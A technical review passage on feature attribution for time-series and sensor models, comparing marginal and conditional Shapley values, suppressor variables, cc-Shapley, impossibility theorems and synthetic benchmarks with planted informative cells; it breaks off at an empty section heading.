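Marginal Shapley values use readings from the first thermometer's whole record, regardless of what the second one shows. Those readings average 0, so v is 0. Conditional Shapley values use only the first thermometer's readings from times when the second reads 1. If the readings are standardised and Gaussian, the average of this subset is the correlation times the known reading, 0.9 × 1, so v is 0.9.

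Each sensor's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

marginal: φ1 = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, φ2 = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

conditional: φ1 = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.55, φ2 = ½ [(0.9 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.45

With a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so they approach an equal split as the thermometers become duplicates. The second thermometer gets this credit even though unplugging it would not change the output. This mistake cannot occur with marginal values, because a sensor that the function ignores adds exactly 0 in every order.

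However, computing marginal values requires running the model on inputs unlike those in the data. To find v for the second thermometer alone, the software holds its reading at 1 and runs the model with randomly drawn readings for the first, such as −1. When the second thermometer reads 1, the first has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, so a reading of −1 is more than four standard deviations from what the machine would produce. More than a third of the draws are at least three standard deviations away. This does no harm for f = x1, which follows the same formula everywhere. But training does little to determine a neural network's output on such pairs, and marginal values include that output in the average.

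*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that marginal replacement preserves the dependencies among the replaced inputs and breaks only those between replaced and retained inputs.

### The dispute over which values are right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values on causal grounds. They distinguish the true property of an object from the number fed into the algorithm. They argue that an explanation of the algorithm should describe what happens when the number changes, regardless of the true property. In a plant, this would mean overwriting one value in the data stream between the sensors and the model. Overwriting the second thermometer's value does not heat the pipe, so the first thermometer's reading keeps its usual distribution.

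If Janzing and colleagues are right, SHAP's shortcut is correct and the definition it was meant to approximate is wrong. They hoped to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average. They illustrate the problem with two binary inputs that always agree and a model that uses only the first. When both inputs are 1, the output exceeds its average by ½, and conditional values attribute ¼ to each input.

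Many papers call marginal values "interventional", which can mislead because these values ignore causal relationships between features, as *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) points out. That paper reserves the word "causal" for values that include those relationships. If a hotter pipe raises the pressure downstream, heating the pipe changes the pressure reading, but overwriting the temperature in the data stream does not. Papers still use these terms inconsistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) classes the work of Frye and co-workers as interventional, whereas *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) classes it as conditional.

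According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and co-workers object that marginal values evaluate the model on impossible data points. Chen and colleagues accept both this objection and Janzing's, and conclude that the choice depends on the application. For a linear model with weights β and average readings μ, they give the marginal value of input i as

φi = βi (xi − μi).

A linked input therefore has no effect on the score. Conditional values behave differently. In one example, a linear model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When BMI was included among the features to be scored, conditional values gave it substantial credit and the other features' scores fell. An engineer who adds an unused but correlated channel to a conditional explanation should expect the same effect.

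Chen and colleagues then gave an example supporting each side. In the first, a model predicted loan defaults, and hypothetical applicants changed their highest-scored features, one at a time, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is good evidence that marginal values suit this purpose, but the result is expected, because for a linear model the marginal value equals the change that this procedure measures.

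The second example used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues first fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. They also tried Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, and it helped marginal values recover the genes. This suggests that an analyst who wants to learn about the machine can change the model instead of the attribution method.

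A retrained model might read the second thermometer instead, g = x2, with nearly the same accuracy. Marginal scores would change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, which is correct because the models differ. Conditional scores would change only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, which is more useful to someone who wants to know which thermometers carry the information.

Conditional values are also much harder to compute, because the analyst has to estimate how every set of sensors depends on every other. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found them highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, if an analyst estimates the conditional average from past windows that match the known readings exactly, and no reading ever repeats, the only matching window is the one being explained. v(S) then equals the full output for every set except the empty one. Whichever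 sensor comes first receives all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every sensor an equal share, including those the model ignores. Smoothing or a fitted distribution avoids this result but adds another model whose errors affect the scores.

Marginal values seem the better choice for finding which sensors a model's output depends on, provided the analyst remembers that some of the dependence may appear only for inputs unlike those in the data. Grouping sensors helps when they are very strongly correlated. If the two thermometers are treated as one unit, both methods give the pair a score of 1. The explanation then no longer separates the two thermometers, which are hard to tell apart from the data anyway.

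### DAG-faithfulness

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, extends the dispute to links between successive readings of one sensor. It argues that standard attribution methods fail a criterion it calls DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a diagram of arrows without loops. The model's graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. The explanation's graph includes only the inputs whose average scores exceed a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if the two graphs imply the same independencies.

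In practice, this amounts to two conditions. Models that agree on all real data must receive the same scores, and an input must score zero if it is independent of the output given the remaining inputs. Conditional Shapley values break the second condition in the thermometer example, where x2 adds no information about the output once x1 is known. Marginal Shapley values satisfy the second condition in that example but can break the first.

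The preprint tests these conditions on three models with two inputs, an earlier reading x1 and a later reading x2 of the same sensor:

f1 = βx2

f2 = βx2 + γx1

f3 = βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1)

For f1 and f2, the later reading is δ times the earlier one plus random noise. For f3 there is no noise, so x2 = δx1 exactly. The extra term in f3 is then always zero, so f3 returns the same output as f1. According to the preprint, x1 should therefore score zero under f1 and f3 but not under f2. The table shows the preprint's scores for x1, including those from ShapTime, a Shapley method for forecasting models, and TS-MULE, a version of LIME for time series.

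| Method | f1 (expected: zero) | f2 (expected: nonzero) | f3 (expected: zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

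The preprint describes the last three methods as the most promising because they replace readings with more realistic values. But FIT and WinIT assign x1 a score of zero under every model, as would a method that didn't use x1 at all. Dynamask passes all three tests only because a score of 0.01 counts as detecting the input under f2, although the same score counts as a failure for TS-MULE under f1.

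Most of the failures are in the f3 column, but whether they count as failures depends on what it means for a model to use an input. Let β, γ and δ all be 1, so that f1 = x2 and f3 = 2x2 − x1. If both readings are 5, both models return 5. If a transmission fault then replaces x1 with 0, f1 still returns 5 but f3 returns 10. The two models differ only on inputs unlike those in the data, which a broken sensor can produce. The extra term in f3, x2 − x1, checks whether the two readings agree, much like the reconstruction errors that anomaly detectors compute. An explanation that hid this term would conceal how the model behaves when the readings disagree.

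The first condition would also require identical maps for the compressor models D − O and V, although they share no sensors. Identical maps may be reasonable for someone studying the machine, but they would not describe the particular model.

The preprint's definition also has a problem when x2 is an exact function of x1. The preprint removes the arrow from x1 because x1 adds nothing once x2 is known. But x2 also adds nothing once x1 is known, so its arrow must be removed too. The graph for f1 then has no arrows, even though the output is βx2 and varies with every reading. The preprint's diagram keeps the arrow from x2. Under the second condition, both inputs would have to score zero, so no method could satisfy completeness.

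Exact relationships of this kind occur in sensor data, such as the fuel-flow ratio in the successor to C-MAPSS. Any two of the ratio, the fuel flow and the pressure determine the third. If a model received all three, the definition would remove the arrows from each of them, no matter how heavily the model relied on them.

Some of the preprint's mathematics also conflicts with its results. According to its first theorem, both marginal and conditional SHAP give x1 a nonzero score under a model like f1. The proof works for conditional values but fails for marginal ones, because x1 has a weight of zero in f1, and the table shows 0.00 for KernelSHAP. According to an appendix, such methods cannot distinguish f1 from f2 when γ = −2βδ, but the argument there uses the average output given x1 alone, which is a conditional quantity. According to a further remark, a nonzero average gradient guarantees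 an arrow, but f3 is a counterexample.

The preprint establishes that gradients and marginal values can differ between models that no real data could distinguish. This is a useful warning against treating an attribution map as a description of the process, but it does not show that the map misdescribes the model.

### Sensors that cancel noise

The same calculation works for suppressor variables, such as the outside thermometer in the compressor model D − O. Let x1 = s + n and x2 = n, where s is the signal to estimate and n is unrelated noise. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly.

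Suppose s and n are independent standard Gaussian variables, with s = 1 and n = 2. The two sensors then read 3 and 2, and the model outputs 1. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give the sensors scores of 3 and −2.

Conditional values reduce the suppressor's score but do not remove it. Given x1 = 3 alone, the best estimate attributes half the reading to the signal, so v = 1.5. Given x2 alone, v = 0, because the noise says nothing about the signal. The scores are

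φ1 = ½ [1.5 + (1 − 0)] = 1.25, φ2 = ½ [0 + (1 − 1.5)] = −0.25.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived such scores for a more general case. Their target is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. The first input is the target plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s1, and the second is only noise, with standard deviation s2. The two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier then weights the inputs in the ratio

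1 : −c × s1 / s2.

The suppressor has a nonzero weight whenever c is not zero. Gradients equal the weights, and LIME's scores are approximately proportional to them. Wilming and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling an input) and both versions of SHAP also give the suppressor nonzero importance. These scores would pass a removal test, because removing the suppressor makes the model less accurate.

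They add that trusting only the highest scores does not help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's. This depends partly on the units. If the analyst standardises both inputs, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's becomes c × s1 / √(1 + s1²), which is always below 1 in size, so the informative input ranks first.

That protection disappears as soon as the model splits its weight among several informative sensors. Suppose a second duct thermometer duplicates the first, and a model averages the two before subtracting the outside temperature, giving weights of ½, ½ and −1. If wear and air temperature each have a standard deviation of 1, each duct reading has a standard deviation of √2. Raising a reading by one standard deviation then changes the output by about 0.71 for either duct thermometer and by 1 for the outside one. A ranking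 that is faithful to the model therefore puts the outside thermometer first, even though its reading is unrelated to wear.

### The demand for statistical association

Haufe and colleagues conclude that an attribution method should have the statistical association property, which means that any input it marks as important must be statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary for most uses of attribution, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding where to intervene. They argue that a user who sees a highlighted sensor will assume it is related to the fault. A single example in which a method marks a suppressor as important is enough to prove that the method does not guarantee the property.

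Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested how much this matters with more inputs. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each attribution method separated the informative pixels from the others by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost perfect, and SHAP did moderately well. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which had only the distractor, than to the lower left, which had only the signal.

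The best results came from methods that use the correlations in the data. One, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the compressor example, the outside thermometer gets a score of zero, as required. But if the vibration sensor is among the recorded channels, it gets the same score as the duct thermometer, even though the model D − O does not use it. Pattern identifies which sensors carry information about wear, and a model that predicts wear well serves only as a convenient substitute for the wear itself.

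An obvious objection to this demand is that it changes the question. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish the inputs that influence a model from those related to its target, and most attribution methods aim to identify the first group. Haufe and colleagues also concede that different users need different explanations. They mention a developer who wants to drop unused inputs and needs to know every input the model uses. If the developer dropped the outside thermometer because it was unrelated to wear, the model would start to predict worn blades on hot days.

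The two sides also consider different changes when they ask whether an input matters. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output of a model like D − O does not change with the suppressor. This holds if the air gets 5 degrees warmer, because both thermometers rise and the difference stays the same. But if the outside thermometer drifts up by 5 degrees, the estimated wear falls by 5. Janzing's argument concerns this second kind of change. Maintenance staff deal with faulty thermometers as well as hot weather, so they have good reason to want an explanation that marks the suppressor, as long as nobody presents the suppressor as a sign of wear.

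Requiring association with the target is also too strict when inputs are informative only together. Suppose a tank overflows when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing one valve's position doesn't change the probability of an overflow, so marking either valve violates the property, even though the two together determine the outcome. Yet the property is too weak to establish that an explanation is correct, since a blank map satisfies it.

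### Shapley values with a causal diagram

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the joint effects of several inputs without giving credit to suppressors. They replace the model's output with the target Y itself and define the importance of input Xj in the context of other inputs S as

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Here do(S) means setting the context inputs by intervention rather than merely observing them. The cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

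In the paper's main example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. 15% of patients have diabetes. If the test shows 125, the probability of diabetes is above 99% for a patient who skipped breakfast but below 5% for one who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates, because the meal explains the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

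Statisticians call glucose a collider because both the disease and the meal affect it. Observing a collider creates an association between its causes, but setting it by intervention does not. If a laboratory fixed the glucose level, that level would no longer provide information about the disease or the meal, so the cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates is zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the same holds for any input that the causal diagram separates from the target. They also checked the effect of one context variable in 3,000 random linear systems, using an algorithm to infer the diagram from the data. Where the context variable acted mainly as a collider, intervening on it barely changed the other input's importance, whereas observing it usually had a larger effect.

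In the noise-cancelling example, if x2 is treated as the direct cause of the noise in x1, cc-Shapley gives x1 a score of 1.25 and x2 a score of 0. This removes the suppressor's score of −0.25 and leaves x1's score unchanged. The scores now add up to 1.25 instead of the output of 1, so an engineer could not read them as shares of the prediction.

The method has larger limitations for sensor data. It needs the causal diagram and two fitted models for every input and context. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects several recorded ones, which is usually false for sensors on one machine. Here, the unrecorded air affects both the outside thermometer and the duct thermometer. Setting the outside thermometer's reading by intervention would give no information about the air, so the duct thermometer would lose the benefit of the correction and score 1.5. Martin and Haufe tested only static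 data, not time series.

cc-Shapley scores the relation between inputs and target without reference to any particular trained model, so the models D − O and V would receive the same explanation. It may be useful for studying wear, but it cannot show whether a particular RUL network depends on the outside thermometer.

### Impossibility theorems

The results so far concern correlated inputs. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, PNAS, 2024) proves a different kind of limit, which does not require correlation. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorems also assume a fairly rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores answer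 some questions about a model's behaviour near a given input no better than random guessing.

An example with one sensor shows the mechanism. Let the baseline be 0 and the present reading 2. One model is f(x) = x. Another model, g, rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit, so g(2) = 2. Under completeness, the sensor's score must be 2 for both models, but a slightly higher reading would raise the output of f and lower that of g.

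An engineer who sees only the score cannot tell which model's output would rise and which would fall. Using any rule, even a random one, the engineer would answer "up" equally often for both models. The same problem arises with many sensors if the model adds a separate term for each, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each term as if it were alone.

The theorems describe what can happen within a class of models, not how often it happens in trained networks. Restricting the class can rule out the problem. For a linear model, dividing a sensor's score by the reading's distance from the baseline gives the sensor's exact weight, whose sign shows which way the output would move. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them. In the example, they immediately distinguish f from g, as does running the model again at a reading of 2.1. Bilodeau and co-authors similarly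 conclude that once the user has defined the question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a general-purpose attribution method.

If a complete method, either Integrated Gradients or exact marginal Shapley values, gives a sensor a nonzero score, the model's output must depend on that sensor for some inputs, though possibly only for inputs outside the data distribution. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the sensor, because a function that rises along the path from the baseline to the input and then returns to its baseline value also scores zero.

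## Synthetic time series in which the informative sensors are known

The proofs in the previous section concern models simple enough to write out as formulas. Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a trained network, so researchers create data in which they at least know where the information is. They generate artificial series, add a signal that indicates the class to a few cells, and leave only noise in the rest. They then train a network, check that it classifies accurately, and compare its attribution maps with the planted cells. Ideally, only the planted cells carry information about the class, so an accurate network must use at least some of them.

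Precision and recall measure how well the map matches the planted cells. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are planted, and recall is the share of planted cells that the map highlights. If a window has 50 sensors and only five carry the signal, all at step 20, a map that highlights every sensor at that step has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Scoring only the time steps would give the same map a perfect result, even though it doesn't show an engineer which sensors mattered.

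### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) describe *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* as the first systematic comparison of attribution methods across several types of network on multivariate series. Each window had 50 sensors and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They filled the cells with noise from one of seven processes, including Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each reading stays close to the one before. In most data sets, they then added 1 to the cells chosen to be informative for one class and subtracted 1 from those cells for the other.

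Combining ten layouts of planted cells with seven kinds of noise gave 70 data sets. In some layouts, the planted cells formed a box in the middle of the window, and in others the box moved from sample to sample. Normal boxes covered more than 35% of the window and small ones less than 10%. The "rare feature" layouts made a few sensors informative at most time steps, and the "rare time" layouts made most sensors informative for a short period. Each covered less than 5% of the window. In two other layouts, the class depended on where the signal was rather than its value.

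Two of the four types of network were LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, and one of these could also attend to the inputs at earlier steps. The other two were a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis, and a Transformer. Ismail and colleagues applied ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, occlusion and Shapley sampling. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%. As a control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method among the cells.

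For each map, they highlighted the top cells that together held a given percentage of the total score, and repeated this for percentages from 0 to 100. They also weighted each cell by its score:

precision = (scores of highlighted planted cells) / (scores of all highlighted cells)

recall = (scores of highlighted planted cells) / (scores of all planted cells).

The areas under the resulting curves are called AUP for precision, AUR for recall and AUPR for the two combined. The weighting makes high recall easier to reach, because a planted cell with a score of zero adds nothing to the denominator. For example, a map that puts its whole score on one of ten planted cells has a weighted recall of 1.

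The results were poor. Maps often highlighted the right time steps, but they highlighted nearly every sensor in those steps, regardless of the sensors' readings. Recall across sensors was very high and precision very low, as in the example above. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, and no method was clearly better than the others.

Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highlighted cells with fresh noise from the original process and measured how fast the network's accuracy fell. On the LSTM, no method's curve was clearly distinct from the curve for shuffled scores. On the TCN, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the window, produced the steepest fall on every data set. But the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall, so the two kinds of test gave conflicting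 results about which maps were good.

A comparison by Ismail and colleagues suggests that the arrangement of the data affects whether the maps identify the informative sensors. The maps picked out the informative cells when an image network received the whole window as a picture, and they were also readable when the TCN received all the cells as one long series. When the TCN received two or more series side by side, its maps again highlighted time steps but failed to separate the sensors. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods mix up the time and sensor dimensions, but left the mathematical cause open. They also warned against treating sensor data as images, since this often makes the model worse.

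### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

The maps were better at finding informative time steps than informative sensors, so Ismail and colleagues proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which handles time steps and sensors separately. It can be added to any attribution method.

1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. Set all sensors at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the relevance of that time step. Repeat for every step.
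3. At each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one sensor at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the relevance of that sensor.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the score of the cell.

The earlier example, f = (A2 − A1) × B2, has readings of 1 and 3 for A and 4 and 2 for B. The gradients for A1, A2, B1 and B2 are −2, 2, 0 and 2. Blanking step 1 changes them to −2, 2, 0 and 3, so that step has a relevance of 1. Blanking step 2 gives 0, 0, 0 and −1, so its relevance is 7. Blanking the cells one at a time gives relevances of 1 for A1, 3 for A2, 0 for B1 and 4 for B2. The final scores are 1, 21, 0 and 28. A threshold of 2 would remove step 1, and A1 would then score zero even though the output depends on it.

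The table shows the published scores for the TCN on two of the layouts. DeepSHAP was the best of the ordinary methods listed.

| Method | Middle box: AUPR | AUP | AUR | Moving box: AUPR | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
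| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling improved every score, but the scores remained low. On average, a random ranking has a precision equal to the share of planted cells, which is above 0.35 for a box of normal size. If these are normal boxes, a precision of 0.38 is at best slightly better than random. Ismail and colleagues also found that rescaling visibly improved the maps for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP.

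When combined with plain gradients, the method scores every cell zero on a linear model such as D − O, because the gradients are the same whatever the readings are and blanking a cell doesn't change them. Rescaling also removes the sign of the scores and their connection with the size of the output. The method also requires a lot of computation. For a window of 50 by 50, it needs 300 extra maps if the threshold removes 90% of the time steps, and 2,550 if it removes none. A version that scores whole time steps and whole sensors independently needs 100.

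### Successor tasks and their scores

Later papers mostly use four smaller tasks. In two of these, again called rare time and rare feature (or rare observation), the model is a formula rather than a trained network. It adds up the squares of the readings in the planted cells, so it certainly uses all of those readings. The other two tasks, Switch-Feature and State, have a trained network and a hidden state that changes over time, and the sensor that determines the label changes with that state.

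These papers also use AUP and AUR, but in a form that *TimeSAE* (2026) takes from Crabbé and van der Schaar. This form computes precision and recall for the cells above a threshold, then averages each over all thresholds in the range of mask values. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the average recall equals the average score of the planted cells. For example, if three planted cells score 1, 0.2 and 0.1 and all other cells score 0, AUP is a perfect 1 but AUR is only 0.43. AUR is therefore higher for methods that give every planted cell a score near 1, as masks are meant to do.

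This probably explains why Liu and colleagues found an AUP of 1.00 but an AUR of only 0.13 for Integrated Gradients in both rare tasks. When the output is a sum of squares and the baseline is all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives each planted cell its squared reading, which is exactly what the cell adds to the output, and gives every other cell zero. These attributions are as accurate as possible, but squared readings vary widely, so their average is far below their maximum. On rare time, the mask methods had a much higher AUR, with 0.67 for Dynamask, 0.88 for Extrmask (which also learns its replacement values) and 0.97 for ContraLSP, Liu and colleagues' own method. These higher figures show that the masks are close to all-or-nothing, not that Integrated Gradients missed anything.

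Two teams have published scores on Switch-Feature, where the model is a GRU, another recurrent network. The last column shows cumulative prediction difference (CPD), a removal test that Jang and colleagues designed. It adds up how much the output changes as the highest-scored cells are removed one after another.

| Method | AUP, Liu and colleagues | AUR, Liu and colleagues | AUP, Jang and colleagues | AUR, Jang and colleagues | CPD |
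|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| Dynamask | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.069 |
| Extrmask | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| ContraLSP | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| TIMING | – | – | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |

The general methods do much better here than Ismail and colleagues' 2020 results suggest. Integrated Gradients and LIME have a precision (AUP) above 0.9 on a recurrent network, so the 2020 conclusion about the LSTM does not hold for every recurrent network and task. Dynamask has lower precision but higher recall (AUR), which may only mean that it highlights too many cells. A map that gave every cell the top score would have an AUR of 1 and an AUP equal to the share of planted cells.

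The two teams' results agree closely on Switch-Feature but not on State. Liu and colleagues reported an AUP of 0.87 and an AUR of 0.77 for Extrmask on State, while Jang and colleagues reported 0.557 and 0.012. An AUR of 0.012 means the mask was almost blank on the planted cells. The cause is unclear, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust small differences between methods.

Authors usually test their own method, which is another reason for caution. The paper that introduced ContraLSP reports that it has the best AUP and AUR on Switch-Feature. *ShapeX* (2025), which scores short characteristic patterns, reports an AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) that is on average 58% higher than the second-best method's, with a slightly lower AUP. It also reports that some competing methods tend to mark outliers as important. Jang and colleagues are a partial exception, because they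 acknowledge that TIMING is not the best at recovering the planted cells. They argue that CPD is a better guide to what the model uses, but CPD is their own measure, so others need to confirm TIMING's lead on it.

Some newer tests could not detect the main failure found in 2020. In *TimeSliver* (2026), the ground truth for the synthetic data has only one entry per time step, so a method that finds the right moment but highlights every sensor would get a perfect score.

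### A shared toolkit

Each team has tended to write its own data generator, which makes results hard to compare. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that generates the series, records the planted cells and scores the attribution maps. Each series is x = n + f, where n is a background such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and f is a pattern that is zero outside its planted stretch. In the package's example, each series has 100 steps. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other a burst of oscillation, each covering 30% of the series at a random position. When there are several sensors, the user can give each sensor its own background and pattern and choose whether the patterns coincide in time.

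The package includes eight scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on planted cells, and relevance rank accuracy measures whether the top-ranked cells are planted. The pointing game uses only the highest-scored cell, so a map can pass it even if most of its attribution falls outside the planted cells. The others are AUC-PR, AUC-ROC, two measures of the gap between the map and the planted mask, and the average standardised score on the planted cells.

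AUC-PR needs a correction before anyone compares it across tasks, because its value for a random map equals the share p of planted cells. Baer and three co-authors used a normalised version in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), on which a random map scores 0 and a perfect one 1:

(AUC-PR − p) / (1 − p).

After correction for chance, an AUC-PR of 0.40 becomes 0.08 if 35% of the cells are planted and 0.37 if 5% are. When a paper reports only raw values, a method can look good simply because the data contain more planted cells.

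Baer also warns about shortcuts, which are differences between the classes that a data generator can create by accident and that the network may learn instead of the planted pattern. For example, if an analyst adds a tall pulse to one class and then rescales every series to the same mean and spread, the noise outside the pulse becomes smaller in that class. A network could then recognise the class from cells that the mask marks as uninformative.

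### Signals that no single cell holds

All of these tests assume that the signal is located in specific cells of the window. Precision and recall are undefined for a vibration frequency or a trend, because no set of cells is the correct answer.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, called such properties latent features. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on simulated series and knew of no method that could highlight a latent feature. *What about the Latent Space?* (2023) extended the work to ten experiments and six classifiers. In four experiments, the class depended on a pattern that covered a fifth of the series and appeared at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the series were sums of one or more sine waves and the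 class depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave; the saliency maps for these six were not interpretable.

Part of this failure may be due to the classifiers. On the phase experiments, the ordinary LSTM had an accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing, so its map could not be expected to show the phase. Ismail and colleagues' 95% rule would have excluded it. But weak classifiers do not explain the amplitude and frequency results, since all six classifiers had accuracies above 0.9 on both, and most were close to 1 on amplitude.

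*What about the Latent Space?* also ran tests on a well-known set of bearing vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University, and gives practical advice. If only one segment is highlighted, the model has probably found a local pattern. If the map is unreadable, the analyst can look for a similar series from the other class and compare the two visually. Engineers who already suspect a frequency can compute it and give it to the model as a separate input, so that it gets its own score.

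A different solution keeps the model unchanged but explains its output in terms of frequencies. The analyst converts the series x into its frequencies z with a Fourier transform and puts the inverse transform in front of the model. The combined function f(inverse(z)) returns the same output as f(x), but its inputs are frequencies, so any attribution method can score them.

Time and frequency attribution maps of the same model can highlight different features. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) tests for this with the uncertainty principle, which states that a signal cannot be concentrated both in a short stretch of time and in a narrow band of frequencies. If the two maps are together more concentrated than the principle allows, they must be highlighting different features. Plain gradients never violated the principle in the paper's tests, because the frequency-domain gradients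 are a Fourier transform of the time-domain gradients. Methods with a baseline favour frequencies with a large amplitude, because these differ most from the baseline. An engineer who looks at only one map may therefore miss some of the features the model responds to.

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this kind on machine faults. The test used simulated signals from a single vibration sensor, sampled 10,000 times per second and divided into windows of 2,000 readings. Each signal contained noise and two trains of decaying impulses, like the repeated knocks of a damaged bearing.

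| Component | Present in | Impulses per second | Frequency of each impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | all three classes | 50 | 1.5 kHz |
| CH | healthy | random, 20 to 200 | random, 1 to 4 kHz |
| C1 | fault 1 | 100 | 2.5 kHz |
| C2 | fault 2 | 125 | 3.5 kHz |

A convolutional network distinguished the classes with 99.98% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then computed maps in the frequency domain and three related domains. Their method, SHEP, approximates SHAP by applying TSHAP's four-output formula to each feature. It averages the change in output when that feature alone is removed from the signal and the change when it alone is added to a background signal. The computation grows linearly with the number of features instead of exponentially, but the scores no longer necessarily add up to the output. For the three-cell product A1 × A2 × B2 = 6 from an earlier section, SHEP with a zero baseline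 gives each cell 3, for a total of 9.

For a signal with fault 2, SHEP gave positive scores to the band around 3.5 kHz, where C2 was present, and to the band around 2.5 kHz, where C1 was absent. It gave scores near zero to C0, which carries no information about the class. Two simpler methods, which only removed or rescaled parts of the signal, identified C2 but not the absence of C1. Engineers reading a SHEP or SHAP map need to know that a high score can mark a missing component. Here, the high score at 2.5 kHz means that the machine is quiet at that frequency.

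Chen and colleagues compared the maps with the known components only by eye. Their numerical score was the cosine similarity between each map and a SHAP map. This measures how well SHEP approximates SHAP, so SHEP could score highly even if SHAP were wrong about the network. The simulation also has only one sensor, so it cannot test whether the method would find the right one among several.

### Planted cells and used cells

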